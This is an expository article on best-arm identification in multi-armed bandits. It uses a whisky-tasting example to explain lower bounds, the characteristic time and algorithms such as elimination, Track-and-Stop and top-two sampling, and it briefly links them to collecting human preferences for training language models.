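# Best-arm identification and transductive bandit designs as models of goal-directed querying

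## What does it mean to look for the best option instead of learning every value?

Best-arm identification is a problem in statistics and machine learning in which someone takes noisy measurements of several options with unknown values, one at a time, to identify the option with the highest value. The options are called arms because researchers picture them as a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and call the general setting a multi-armed bandit problem. Identifying the best option is a narrower aim than estimating every value, because the estimates for the other options can remain imprecise as long as the choice of the best one is correct.

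Suppose a host has five bottles of whisky and wants to pour a guest the one the guest will like most. The guest sips one whisky at a time and scores it out of ten. The same whisky may get a 6 now and an 8 half an hour later, depending on what the guest has just eaten. Over many sips, the five whiskies would average 7.5, 7, 5, 4 and 3, but the host doesn't know these averages and can learn about them only by offering more sips. The host only needs to find the whisky with the highest average, so it doesn't matter whether the worst one averages 3 or 4.

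In the field's terms, each bottle is an option and its long-run average mark is its mean value. One sip followed by one mark is a query, also called a sample or a pull. The gap of an option is the best option's mean value minus its own, so the gaps here are 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A few sips will usually separate a 7.5 from a 3, but separating a 7.5 from a 7 takes many more because the noise in a single mark is larger than the difference. As Stephens (2022) states at the start of *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, the model also assumes that each option's quality stays the same throughout and that the answers about it are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a guest whose palate goes numb after the fourth sip.

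### What a procedure has to decide

Any procedure for this problem has three parts, which Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, call the sampling rule, the stopping rule and the decision rule. The sampling rule picks the next query, the stopping rule determines when to stop querying, and the decision rule chooses an option. All three may use only the answers received so far. The host might keep returning to the two bottles with the highest running averages, stop once one leads by a comfortable margin, and pour that one. This is an adaptive allocation, because each bottle's share of the queries depends on the answers. A host who decides beforehand to take ten sips of each bottle and pour the one with the highest average uses a static allocation.

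There are two usual ways of setting the target. In the fixed-budget setting, the host has a set number of queries, say forty sips, and tries to minimize the probability of naming the wrong bottle. The host can't know that probability in advance because it depends on the unknown gaps. In the fixed-confidence setting, the host chooses an acceptable probability of error, written δ (delta), and tries to meet it with as few sips as possible, without knowing in advance how many that will take. Recent work such as *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) still divides the literature this way, although the settings are closely related. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that its title claim holds up to logarithmic factors.

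A procedure is delta-correct if, on every problem that the setting allows, it eventually stops and names the best option with probability at least 1 − δ. Many papers write δ-PAC instead, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Requiring the guarantee on every problem rules out a procedure that always names the second option without making any queries, since it is right only when that option happens to be the best. A procedure's sample complexity is the number of queries it needs to reach its guarantee. Garivier and Kaufmann use the expected number of queries, while Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, use the number in the worst run.

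Sometimes the best option is so close to its nearest rival that the difference doesn't matter, and if two bottles tie exactly, no number of sips will show which is better. It then makes sense to accept any epsilon-best option, meaning one whose value is within ε (epsilon) of the best. For this looser target, Even-Dar and colleagues start with the simplest procedure, which is to query every option equally often and name the one with the highest average.

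A learner can query each of n options ℓ times, with marks on a scale from 0 to 1, and pick the option with the highest average. An option that is worse than the best by more than ε can win only if its average comes out at least ε/2 too high or the best option's average comes out at least ε/2 too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, limits the probability of each of these errors to exp(−ε²ℓ/2). Summing over the n options shows that ℓ = (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ) queries per option keep the total probability of error below δ.

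For five bottles, an ε of one mark in ten and a δ of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 1,060 sips of each bottle, or 5,300 in all. The total is so large partly because the inequality allows for the most erratic guest possible; a guest whose marks vary little would need far fewer sips. Much of the rest comes from sampling every bottle equally. With the actual gap in the formula in place of ε, about 53 sips of each would be enough to tell the bottle that averages 3 from the best one, but the procedure still takes 1,060 sips of it.

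The probability of error treats every wrong recommendation alike. For this reason Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prefer the simple regret, which is the difference between the average of the best option and that of the one recommended. If the best whisky averages 7.5, recommending one that averages 7 gives a simple regret of 0.5, and recommending one that averages 3 gives 4.5. The right measure depends on the purpose. Stephens gives the example of the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which readers vote on cartoon captions. An editor who must award a prize to the true winner should maximise the probability of naming the best caption, but one who just wants to print something very funny should maximise the expected quality of the caption chosen.

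### Learning without paying for poor choices

The older and better-known bandit problem aims instead to minimize cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps of all the options tried along the way. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, trace this problem to work on medical trials in the 1930s. A doctor has several treatments of unknown effectiveness and a line of patients. Each outcome teaches the doctor something, but a patient who gets a worse treatment is worse off for it. The doctor therefore has to balance exploring the treatments against exploiting the one that looks best so far.

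Best-arm identification is a pure exploration problem, meaning that poor choices made while learning carry no penalty. Only the number of queries and the quality of the final recommendation count. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial for a severe disease with a test of several formulas for a skin cream. The cream's maker tests first and sells later, so only the quality of the marketed cream matters, not the average performance of the creams tested. In the whisky case, ten sips of each bottle add up to a cumulative regret of 110 marks, whereas pure exploration counts them as fifty queries.

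Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict. Their theorem covers three or more options with yes-or-no answers, where all the mean values differ and none equals 1. If a procedure guarantees that its cumulative regret grows no faster than some function f(n) of the number of queries n, then for some ordering of the options its expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·f(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The cumulative regret of good regret-minimising procedures grows like the logarithm of n, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n, whereas equal sampling makes it shrink exponentially. This happens because a regret-minimising procedure soon almost stops querying options that look inferior. If the best option has an unlucky start, it gets too few further queries to correct the estimate.

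This theorem applies to large n. Bubeck and colleagues found, both in theory and in simulation, that some procedures designed for low cumulative regret beat equal sampling when the number of queries is small or moderate. People answer only a small number of questions, so the theorem alone doesn't justify spreading them evenly over the options.

Questions to a person usually belong with pure exploration because a question takes about the same time, attention or money whether it concerns a good option or a bad one. Asking whether someone would like to live next to an airport does not make them live there. Stephens imagines a small clothing shop that pays to show web users a mini-questionnaire. Each user rates one sweater design from one to three, and the shop can afford 500 responses before it commits to a design. Pure exploration fits this case only if rating a sweater does not change anyone's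 later wish to buy one. It fits less well when the query makes someone experience the option, as with a drug. The whisky host's case is in between, since a guest may not want a tenth sip of the worst bottle.

### Where the problem comes from

Statisticians studied this problem long before computer scientists did. In the early 1950s they usually used the analysis of variance, which tests whether several means are all equal. In 1954 Bechhofer recast such problems as rankings. The experimenter chooses the desired probability of a correct ranking and the differences that matter, then calculates how many observations to take from each population. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, explains that this calculation is easy because a sample large enough for the least favourable case is large enough for all wider leads. In that case, every rival is exactly the specified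 distance behind the best. Bechhofer's method became known as the indifference-zone approach, and it gives no guarantee when a rival is closer than the specified distance. The guarantee of an epsilon-best option is strictly stronger, as Russo (2018) notes in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, because it also holds in those close cases.

Bechhofer fixed the sample size in advance, whereas Chernoff used the results so far to choose the next experiment and decide when to stop. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1992, reprinting a 1959 article) opens with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative, who uses the results to build more informative ones, and who stops when the evidence seems sufficient. His method takes the hypothesis that currently looks most plausible, finds the rival hypotheses that would overturn the conclusion, and runs the experiment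 that best separates the current favourite from the rival that is hardest to rule out. It is optimal in the limit where the loss from taking an observation becomes very small relative to the loss from a mistake. Chernoff acknowledged that the method is weak early on, when it gives an estimate from a handful of observations as much weight as one from thousands. In other statisticians' simulations at error rates of about 5 per cent, a rival method did better. Russo observed that one can formulate best-arm identification as a problem of exactly Chernoff's type, and was surprised that the literature had not discussed the connection.

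The machine-learning line begins with *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2002), which brought the "probably approximately correct" guarantee to bandits. This guarantee requires a procedure to find an option within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Sampling all n options equally takes on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) queries in total, and the paper gave a procedure that needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ). It also gave a procedure whose number of queries depends on the actual values in the problem rather than on the worst case. Bubeck and colleagues then supplied the framework of pure exploration and simple regret, motivated partly by programs that play Go, where simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one.

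### Questions as queries

The same terms describe finding out what a person wants. The person's values correspond to the unknown means, and the questioner corresponds to the host.

| Term | The whisky host | Learning what a person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Option | a bottle | a possible behaviour, plan or product |
| Mean value | the guest's long-run average mark | how much the person values that behaviour |
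| Query | one sip and one mark | one question and its answer |
| Noise | marks that vary from sip to sip | answers that would vary if the question came again |
| Gap | how far a bottle falls short of the favourite | how much the person would lose by getting that behaviour and not the best one |
| Recommendation | the bottle poured | the behaviour adopted |

Researchers who train language models on human judgements have taken up this view. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (2026) lists best-arm identification as one way to decide which preferences to collect from people. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, the options are policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation. People compare two recorded stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. The aim is to find the best policy by combining an existing,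 possibly biased set of these comparisons with new ones chosen by pure exploration.

The table assumes that the person has stable values and that their answers are right on average, which is a stronger assumption about people than about slot machines. Also, the host in the whisky case can offer a sip of any bottle, but a person usually cannot rate a whole policy directly, so the asker has to ask about something smaller and infer the policy's value from the answers.

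## Why can the best option be found with fewer queries than it takes to estimate every value?

The host who samples every bottle equally takes far more sips of the three worst whiskies than are needed to rule them out. A better procedure would take most of its sips from the two bottles that average 7.5 and 7. For any given set of values, Garivier and Kaufmann calculated a lower bound on the average number of queries that a delta-correct procedure needs. The same calculation gives the share of the queries that each option should get.

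### Ruling out the problems where the answer would change

Suppose the true averages are 7.5, 7, 5, 4 and 3. The guest's marks might also have come from a slightly different list, such as 7.2, 7.3, 5, 4 and 3, where the second bottle is the best. Call the true list μ, and call a list λ an alternative if a different option has the highest mean. The list 7.5, 7, 5, 4 and 3.5 is not an alternative, because the first bottle is still the best. Someone who only wants to find the best bottle can use fewer queries because they don't have to tell that list from μ, as someone estimating every value would.

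A delta-correct procedure has to be right on the alternatives as well as on the true list. It therefore names the first bottle with probability at least 1 − δ on the true list and at most δ on an alternative, where that answer is wrong. Only the guest's marks differ between the two cases, so they must provide enough evidence to move the probability of naming the first bottle from near one to near zero.

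The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly data reveal which of two distributions produced them. To compute it, take the probability of a mark under the true mean, divide it by the probability of the same mark under the alternative mean, take the logarithm, and average over the marks that the true mean produces. When the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ, the result for an option a is

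d(μₐ, λₐ) = (μₐ − λₐ)² / (2σ²)

where μₐ is the option's mean on the true list and λₐ its mean on the alternative. A difference twice as large makes each mark four times as informative. Sips of a bottle with the same mean on both lists give no evidence either way.

Adding this up over all the queries gives the expected evidence against the alternative. A lemma that Kaufmann and Garivier use for both regret minimization and best-arm identification sets a minimum for that total:

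N₁·d(μ₁, λ₁) + N₂·d(μ₂, λ₂) + … ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ)

Here Nₐ is the expected number of queries of option a. The right-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins, one with probability δ of landing heads and the other with probability 1 − δ. It equals (1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ), where log is the natural logarithm. At a δ of 5 per cent it is 0.9 × log 19 = 2.65, and for very small δ it is approximately log(1/δ). The lemma holds because reducing the answers to one verdict can lose evidence but never add any.

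### The characteristic time

The inequality holds for every alternative at once. One can apply it to a single well-chosen alternative for each option and add up the results, but Garivier and Kaufmann got a tighter bound by combining all the alternatives. Write N for the expected total number of queries and wₐ for the share that goes to option a. Then N times the sum of the terms wₐ·d(μₐ, λₐ) must reach kl(δ, 1 − δ) for every λ, including the one that makes the sum smallest. That is the alternative which these shares separate worst from the truth. A procedure can choose its shares, so the most it can hope for is the allocation that makes this smallest sum as large as possible:

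1/T* = max over w, min over λ, of [w₁·d(μ₁, λ₁) + w₂·d(μ₂, λ₂) + …]

expected number of queries ≥ T* · kl(δ, 1 − δ)

T*, the characteristic time of the problem, depends on the values and the noise but not on δ. One can read the formula as a game in which a learner commits to the shares and an opponent, who sees them, picks the alternative that is hardest to rule out with those shares.

With Gaussian noise the opponent's best reply is easy to work out. To make option a the best, the opponent has to close its gap to option 1, written Δₐ. Moving a third option would only make the alternative easier to detect. The cheapest move brings both means to their average, weighted by their shares of the queries. If the bottles at 7.5 and 7 get equally many sips, the hardest alternative to exclude has both at 7.25, with the second a hair ahead. If the first bottle gets more sips than the second, the meeting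 point lies closer to 7.5. The evidence per query against this alternative is

[w₁wₐ / (w₁ + wₐ)] · Δₐ² / (2σ²)

and 1/T* is the largest value that the learner can give to the smallest of these expressions by choosing the shares.

After N queries, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of σ·√(1/(Nw₁) + 1/(Nwₐ)). Multiplying the expression by N gives half the square of the gap, with the gap measured in these standard errors. At a δ of 5 per cent, the bound therefore requires enough queries to put every rival √(2 × 2.65) ≈ 2.3 standard errors behind the best option.

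### Why all the wrong answers become equally hard to rule out

At the best allocation, the expression has the same value for every rival. Suppose instead that the evidence was weakest against option 2 and stronger against option 5. The learner could move a few queries from option 5 to option 2, which would strengthen the weakest evidence while still leaving option 5 easier to exclude. The original shares were therefore not the best ones, and the same argument applies until the evidence against every rival is equal. Garivier and Kaufmann also proved that every option gets a nonzero share, however bad it is, because an option that nobody has queried could have any value.

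The best option's share, w₁, follows a different rule because its queries count in every comparison. One more query of the best option lets the learner drop (wₐ/w₁)² queries of rival a, whose share is wₐ, without weakening the evidence against that rival. At the optimum, these reductions add up to one query across all rivals, since otherwise shifting the shares would lower the total number of queries. This gives w₁² = w₂² + w₃² + …, an identity that appears in *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Kocák, 2022). With two options, each gets half of the queries. With many equally close rivals, the best option gets far more queries than any one of them.

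The split of queries between options depends on the kind of noise. For yes-or-no answers with means of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, Garivier and Kaufmann calculated shares of 39, 42 and 19 per cent of the queries, so the runner-up gets more than the best option.

### How large the characteristic time is

T* has no simple formula in general, but with Gaussian noise Garivier and Kaufmann showed that it lies within a factor of two of a simple sum. The best option has no gap of its own, so it borrows the runner-up's. Then

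Σ 2σ²/Δₐ² ≤ T* ≤ 2 · Σ 2σ²/Δₐ²

where the sum runs over all the options, including the best.

Both bounds follow from a short calculation. At the optimum every expression equals 1/T*, so 1/w₁ + 1/wₐ = Δₐ²T*/(2σ²). Each term on the left is smaller than the right-hand side, so wₐ must exceed 2σ²/(Δₐ²T*), and w₁ must exceed the same quantity with the runner-up's gap. The shares add up to one, so T* must exceed the sum. The upper bound comes from giving each option a share in proportion to 1/Δₐ², using the runner-up's gap for the best option. The expression for every rival is then at least 1 divided by twice the sum, so T* is at most twice the sum. Because T* also exceeds the sum, a learner who knew the gaps and queried in these proportions would need at most twice the ideal number of queries.

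### A hundred options with one close rival

Suppose there are 100 options and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One rival is 0.1 behind the best option and the other 98 are 0.5 behind. With equal shares, each option gets 0.01 of the queries, so w₁wₐ/(w₁ + wₐ) is 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005. The evidence per query against the close rival is 0.005 × 0.1²/2 = 0.000025, and its reciprocal is 40,000. The evidence per query against each distant rival is 0.005 × 0.5²/2 = 0.000625, which is 25 times as much. Equal sampling therefore excludes the distant rivals much earlier than the close one, but continues to give them 98% of its queries.

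For the ideal shares, Barrier and colleagues reduce the whole problem to one equation with one unknown, r. The terms 1/(rΔₐ² − 1)², added up over the rivals, must equal 1. Here that means

1/(0.01r − 1)² + 98/(0.25r − 1)² = 1

and r = 202.06 solves it, because the brackets are then 1.0206 and 49.515, and 0.960 + 0.040 = 1. The best option's share is 1/(1 + 1/1.0206 + 98/49.515) = 1/3.959, or 25.3 per cent. Dividing this by a rival's bracket gives the rival's share, which is 24.7 per cent for the runner-up and 0.51 per cent for each of the others. The characteristic time is 2r/w₁ = 404.1/0.2526, or about 1,600.

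Substituting the shares into the original expression confirms this. For the runner-up, 0.2526 × 0.2475/0.5001 is 0.125, which multiplied by 0.005 gives 0.000625. For a distant rival, 0.2526 × 0.0051/0.2577 is 0.005, which multiplied by 0.125 also gives 0.000625. Both equal 1/1,600, so all 99 wrong answers are equally hard to rule out. The simple sum is 2 × 200 + 98 × 8 = 1,184, so T* is between 1,184 and 2,368.

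At a δ of 5 per cent, the lower bound is 1,600 × 2.65, or about 4,240 queries. With equal shares it is 40,000 × 2.65 = 106,000, which is 25 times as many. The ideal allocation gives about 1,070 queries to the best option, about 1,050 to the runner-up, and about 22 to each of the 98 distant options. The standard error is then 0.03 for the best option's average and about 0.2 for each distant option's. Estimating all 100 values as precisely as the best one would take about 107,000 queries.

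The runner-up gets 48.5 times as many queries as a distant rival, although the squared gaps differ only by a factor of 25. When the best option is compared with the runner-up, both averages are about equally noisy, so the best option's noise makes up half of the noise the comparison can tolerate, whereas in the comparison with a distant rival the best option's average is practically exact. Barrier and colleagues say that sharing the best option's queries brings such ratios closer to 1, but under their formula it moves them further from 1. In their five-option example, rivals with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 get 47.6 and 2.8 per cent of the queries, a ratio of 17, whereas the squared gaps would give 9.

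The figure of 4,200 is a lower bound, and a loose one at a δ of 5 per cent, because it considers one alternative at a time and ignores the extra queries needed to rule out many rivals together. Suppose a learner took 4,240 queries in the ideal shares and then named the option with the highest average. Each of the 99 rivals would be 2.3 standard errors behind the best option and would have about a 1 per cent chance of overtaking it by luck, so on average one of them would. Bringing the sum of these chances below 5 per cent takes about 8,600 queries in the ideal shares and about 54,000 in equal shares, so the saving is roughly sixfold. The equal-shares figure is below 106,000 because a learner who knows that the smallest gap is 0.1 can stop sooner than one whose guarantee must also cover smaller gaps. The saving rises to about 20-fold when δ is one in ten billion and approaches 25-fold as δ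 goes to zero.

Barrier and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of Track-and-Stop, a procedure that isn't given the gaps and that Garivier and Kaufmann designed to reach the bound when δ is very small. With five options whose means were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, one version of it took 3,477 queries on average at a δ of 10 per cent, against a bound of 1,476. At 1 per cent it took 5,584 against 3,782, and at one in 100,000 it took 11,439 against 9,669.

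### When every option may be close to the best

The example saves queries because 98 of the options are far behind the best. A guarantee stated in advance, in terms of only the number of options n, the tolerance ε and the error probability δ, can't rely on such large gaps, because it has to hold even when every rival is about ε behind the best. Equal sampling takes on the order of (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) queries. The n inside the logarithm is there because any of the n − 1 rivals could look best by chance, so the probability of this has to be kept to about δ/n for each one.

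Median Elimination, the improved procedure of Even-Dar and colleagues, removes the n from inside the logarithm. In each round, the learner queries every surviving option equally often and drops those whose averages fall below the median. A few overestimated rivals do no harm as long as they make up less than half of the field, so an error probability of order δ for each option is enough. Each round halves the number of options. It also shrinks the tolerance by a quarter, which multiplies the queries per option by 16/9. Each round therefore takes roughly 8/9 as many queries as the one before, and the total is a constant multiple of the first round's, which is on the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ).

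The saving over equal sampling is thus at most a factor that grows like log n. For 100 options and a δ of 5 per cent, log(n/δ) is 7.6 and log(1/δ) is 3.0, so the saving would be a factor of about 2.5 if the constants were the same, but they differ greatly. In *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer, 2020), the comparison favours equal sampling whenever there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ options.

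*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that no procedure can improve on this order of growth. In its hard case, one coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε/2 and n others are fair. In each alternative, one of the fair coins instead lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, which makes it the best. A learner who tosses a fair coin far fewer than (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) times will too often fail to detect the alternative in which that coin is the best. Any of the n fair coins might be the best, so the learner has to toss each of them about that many times. The derivation of the characteristic time uses the same reasoning, but here no option is far enough below the best to be ruled out with fewer tosses.

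Mannor and Tsitsiklis also considered a learner who knows the list of values in advance and only has to find out which option has which value. The expected number of queries then falls to the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε², where the confidence term log(1/δ) is counted once instead of once for every option. Much of the worst-case number of queries comes from not knowing how good the best option is. For the usual case of unknown values, they proved a second bound that depends on the gaps. Each option whose value is not too far below the best contributes about one over its squared gap, but never more than 1/ε² because of the tolerance ε.

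Hassidim and colleagues then worked on the constant factor between the best proven upper and lower bounds, which had been more than 300,000. Their algorithm reduces the worst-case number of queries to (n/(2ε²))·log(1/δ) in the limit of many options and small δ, with n at least 1/δ. This is n times the number that Hoeffding's inequality prescribes for learning a single mean to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, so in the worst case, finding a nearly best option takes as many queries as learning every option's mean separately.

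The algorithm mainly needs to avoid underestimating the best option by about ε. Querying that option only (1/(2ε²))·log(1/δ) times makes the chance of this at most δ, and since any option could be the best, all of them need that many queries. Options that look better than they are by chance matter less, because the algorithm can keep a small fraction of the options and query those again.

The matching lower bound covers only elimination algorithms, which query every surviving option once per round and never return to one they have dropped. A procedure that returns to dropped options might do better, but Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that the improvement can be at most a constant factor. The algorithm of Hassidim and colleagues falls back on equal sampling when there are fewer than 100,000 options.

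### When the saving is large

The characteristic time allows a comparison for cases in between. With 100 options, unit noise and a smallest gap of 0.1, equal shares always give a factor of 40,000. The ideal shares give a factor that depends on how many rivals are close, and the equation of Barrier and colleagues yields these values:

| Rivals 0.1 behind | Rivals 0.5 behind | Characteristic time | Saving over equal shares |
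|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1,600 | 25 times |
| 10 | 89 | 4,200 | 9.6 times |
| 50 | 49 | 13,400 | 3.0 times |
| 99 | 0 | 24,000 | 1.7 times |

Even in the last row a small saving remains, because the best option takes part in all 99 comparisons and so should get about 9 per cent of the queries. When all the rivals are equally close to the best option, the saving never exceeds a factor of two, however many options there are, and with only two options there is no saving.

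Let m be the average, over all options, of the squared ratio of the smallest gap to the option's own gap, with the best option counted as 1. The bounds on T* imply that, when δ is small, the saving over equal shares is a factor of between 1/m and 2/m. The number of options therefore matters less than the proportion of them that are nearly as good as the best. With a thousand options, half of them serious contenders, the saving is a factor of at most about four, whereas with twenty options, of which one is a serious contender and eighteen are much worse, it is about ten or more.

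For the five whiskies, m is 0.41, which reduces the number of sips by a factor of about two and a half. The ideal host gives 98 per cent of the sips to the two best whiskies and about one sip in 300 to the whisky that averages 3. But to choose these shares, the host would need to already know which two whiskies are best and how far behind the others are.

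## How does an algorithm choose the right queries before it knows the answer?

An algorithm must decide what to query next while it is still estimating the values, and its early estimates may be badly wrong. Elimination starts by querying all options equally and drops those that have fallen clearly behind. Track-and-Stop calculates what share of queries each option should ideally get if the current estimates are right, then follows those shares. Top-two sampling queries either the option that looks best or its strongest rival at each step, without computing shares.

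A small example can illustrate all three. A host has three whiskies, A, B and C, and has offered ten sips of each. Their average scores so far are 7.5, 7 and 6.5. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the host accepts a 5 per cent chance of naming the wrong bottle as the best.

### When is a lead convincing?

Track-and-Stop and most fixed-confidence top-two methods share one stopping rule, a generalized likelihood ratio test. It compares two explanations of the same marks. One is the list of means that fits the marks best. The other is the best-fitting list in which B is at least as good as A. The logarithm of the ratio between their likelihoods is the evidence for A over B, and with Gaussian noise it equals

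evidence = [N_A·N_B / (N_A + N_B)] · (lead of A over B)² / (2σ²)

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of sips. This is the expression from the lower bound, with counts in place of shares and observed averages in place of true ones. After ten sips of each bottle, the evidence for A is 5 × 0.5²/2 = 0.63 over B and 5 × 1²/2 = 2.5 over C. The host stops once the evidence for the leader over every rival exceeds a threshold, so only the weakest comparison matters.

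The threshold must be higher than the lower bound suggests, which is about log(1/δ), or 3.0 here, because the host looks at the marks after every sip, and each look is another chance for a misleading lead to appear by luck. For yes-or-no answers, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that log(2N(n − 1)/δ) is high enough, where N is the number of queries so far and n is the number of options.

The proof starts from the standard fact that if two lists of means are fixed in advance and one of them is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of the false one has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. The test picks the best-fitting means after seeing the answers, so this fact doesn't apply directly. Garivier and Kaufmann therefore replace the best fit with an average over all possible means, which lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most 2N. This gives the 2N in the threshold. The n − 1 accounts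 for all the rivals that might overtake the best option by luck.

The error probability is guaranteed to stay at or below δ however the learner chooses its queries. Poor choices only waste effort, so designers can experiment freely with the sampling rule.

The proven threshold is cautious. With three options, it is 9.5 after 165 queries. Researchers usually use log((1 + log N)/δ) in simulations instead, which is 4.8 at that point. Nobody had proved this lower threshold safe when Garivier and Kaufmann tried it, but they found it was still over-cautious in practice. Jourdan and Degenne also used it in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm* (2022) and saw error rates several orders of magnitude below δ. The whisky example below uses it too; the higher threshold would roughly double the number of sips.

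### Dropping options that have fallen behind

Elimination is the oldest of the three approaches; Russo traces it to work by Paulson in 1964. In each round, the learner queries every remaining option once, then drops any option once it has enough evidence that the current leader is better. It repeats this until one option is left, which it returns as the answer.

Suppose the three averages stay where they are. The evidence for A over C grows by 1/4 each round and passes the threshold after 19 rounds, so the host stops pouring C. The evidence for A over B grows by 1/16 each round and passes the threshold after 78 rounds. The total is 78 + 78 + 19 = 175 sips, compared with 234 under equal sampling.

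Elimination doesn't need to estimate the ideal shares of queries, because it drops distant rivals early. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* proves a limit on the queries each rival receives when elimination works in phases. The limit is a constant times the rival's noise variance divided by its squared gap, multiplied by a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of options, 1/δ and 1/gap. The algorithm has to keep querying the best option until it eliminates the runner-up.

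Elimination always gives the final two options the same number of queries, whereas the ideal allocation usually gives more to the best one, so elimination cannot reach the lower bound in general. Russo cites a 1982 proof by Jennison and colleagues that on some Gaussian problems every elimination procedure needs substantially more queries than the best adaptive rule. The loss is small when the runner-up is much closer to the best option than the others are, because the ideal shares of the final two are then nearly equal.

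Elimination also suits a fixed budget of queries. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) describes Successive Rejects, in which the learner splits the budget into phases. In each phase, it queries every remaining option a set number of times and then discards the one with the lowest average, even if the evidence is weak, because it must finish within the budget.

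### Track-and-Stop

Track-and-Stop follows the lower bound more literally. After each answer, the learner

1. updates the average of every option;
2. computes the ideal shares as if these averages were the true values;
3. queries the option whose count is furthest below its ideal share of the queries so far;
4. stops when the evidence for the leader over every rival exceeds the threshold.

In the whisky example, the current averages give gaps of 0.5 and 1, for which the ideal shares are 46.9 per cent for A, 46.4 for B and 6.7 for C. After 30 sips, the targets are therefore about 14, 14 and 2. A is 4.1 sips short, B is 3.9 short and C is 8 over, so the next sip goes to A. The answer changes A's average, which shifts the ideal shares slightly, and the host computes them again.

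Step 2 can go wrong when early marks are misleading. Suppose the true best bottle gets two poor marks at the start. Its estimated gap looks large, so its computed share is small, and the host rarely returns to it even though its average most needs correcting. The worst case is when two rivals are exactly tied. If both overtake the best bottle by luck, the procedure can use nearly all its sips trying to tell the two rivals apart, which no number of sips can do. Garivier and Kaufmann note that without a safeguard, there is a positive probability that the procedure never stops.

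Their fix is forced exploration. Whenever some option has fewer than about √N − n/2 queries, the learner queries the least-queried option regardless of the computed shares. With three bottles, this guarantees each one about 8 sips out of the first 100 and about 98 out of the first 10,000. This minimum grows without limit, so every average eventually becomes accurate, but its share of all queries approaches zero. The actual shares therefore converge to the ideal ones. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that for yes-or-no answers, the expected number of queries divided by log(1/δ) approaches the characteristic time as δ goes to zero. In their simulations, the forced queries were rarely needed.

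They also tested the procedure at an error probability of 10 per cent, far from the limit the theorem covers. The options were coins with different chances of heads. Each figure below is an average over 3,000 runs.

| Procedure | Coins at 0.50, 0.45, 0.43, 0.40 | Coins at 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Track-and-Stop, choosing only between leader and best challenger | 3,968 | 1,370 |
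| Elimination with the likelihood-ratio test | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB (queries the leader and the most promising rival together) | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| Elimination with separate confidence intervals | 9,590 | 3,334 |

On both problems, Track-and-Stop needed about half as many queries as KL-LUCB, an earlier method. On the first problem, though, most of the gain came from the likelihood-ratio test rather than from the shares of queries given to each arm, since plain elimination did almost as well once it used a likelihood-ratio test. The older version of elimination drops an arm only when the confidence interval around its average lies wholly below the leader's. The lead must then be large enough to cover the worst case for both averages at once, and with Gaussian noise this takes exactly twice as many rounds as testing the lead itself.

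By the same arithmetic, the better test should halve elimination's queries on the second problem, but it reduced them by only 8 per cent. Garivier and Kaufmann point to the ideal shares of queries, which are 34 per cent for the best coin and 25 per cent for the runner-up, while elimination queries the last two coins equally. A rough Gaussian calculation suggests that this imbalance makes elimination use perhaps a sixth more queries than Track-and-Stop, so most of the gap between 3,078 and 1,406 queries remains unexplained.

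Track-and-Stop's other drawback is the computation needed to solve the optimisation again after every answer. This is easy for Gaussian or yes-or-no answers, but Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, considered it intractable for answers that may follow any distribution on a fixed scale, and left Track-and-Stop out of their experiments.

### Top-two sampling

The variant of Track-and-Stop in the second row of the table queries only the leader or the challenger, which is the rival with the least evidence against it. It still computes the ideal shares to choose between the two. Russo independently showed that the shares are hardly needed. In top-two sampling, the learner picks a leader and a challenger, then queries the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise.

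In this version of the whisky example, the coin is fair and the averages are again held fixed. The challenger is the bottle with the least evidence against it.

| Sips of A, B and C | Evidence for A over B | Evidence for A over C | Threshold | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 4.48 | B |
| 40, 40, 10 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 4.70 | B |
| 70, 70, 10 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.79 | B or C |
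| 77, 77, 11 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 | stop |

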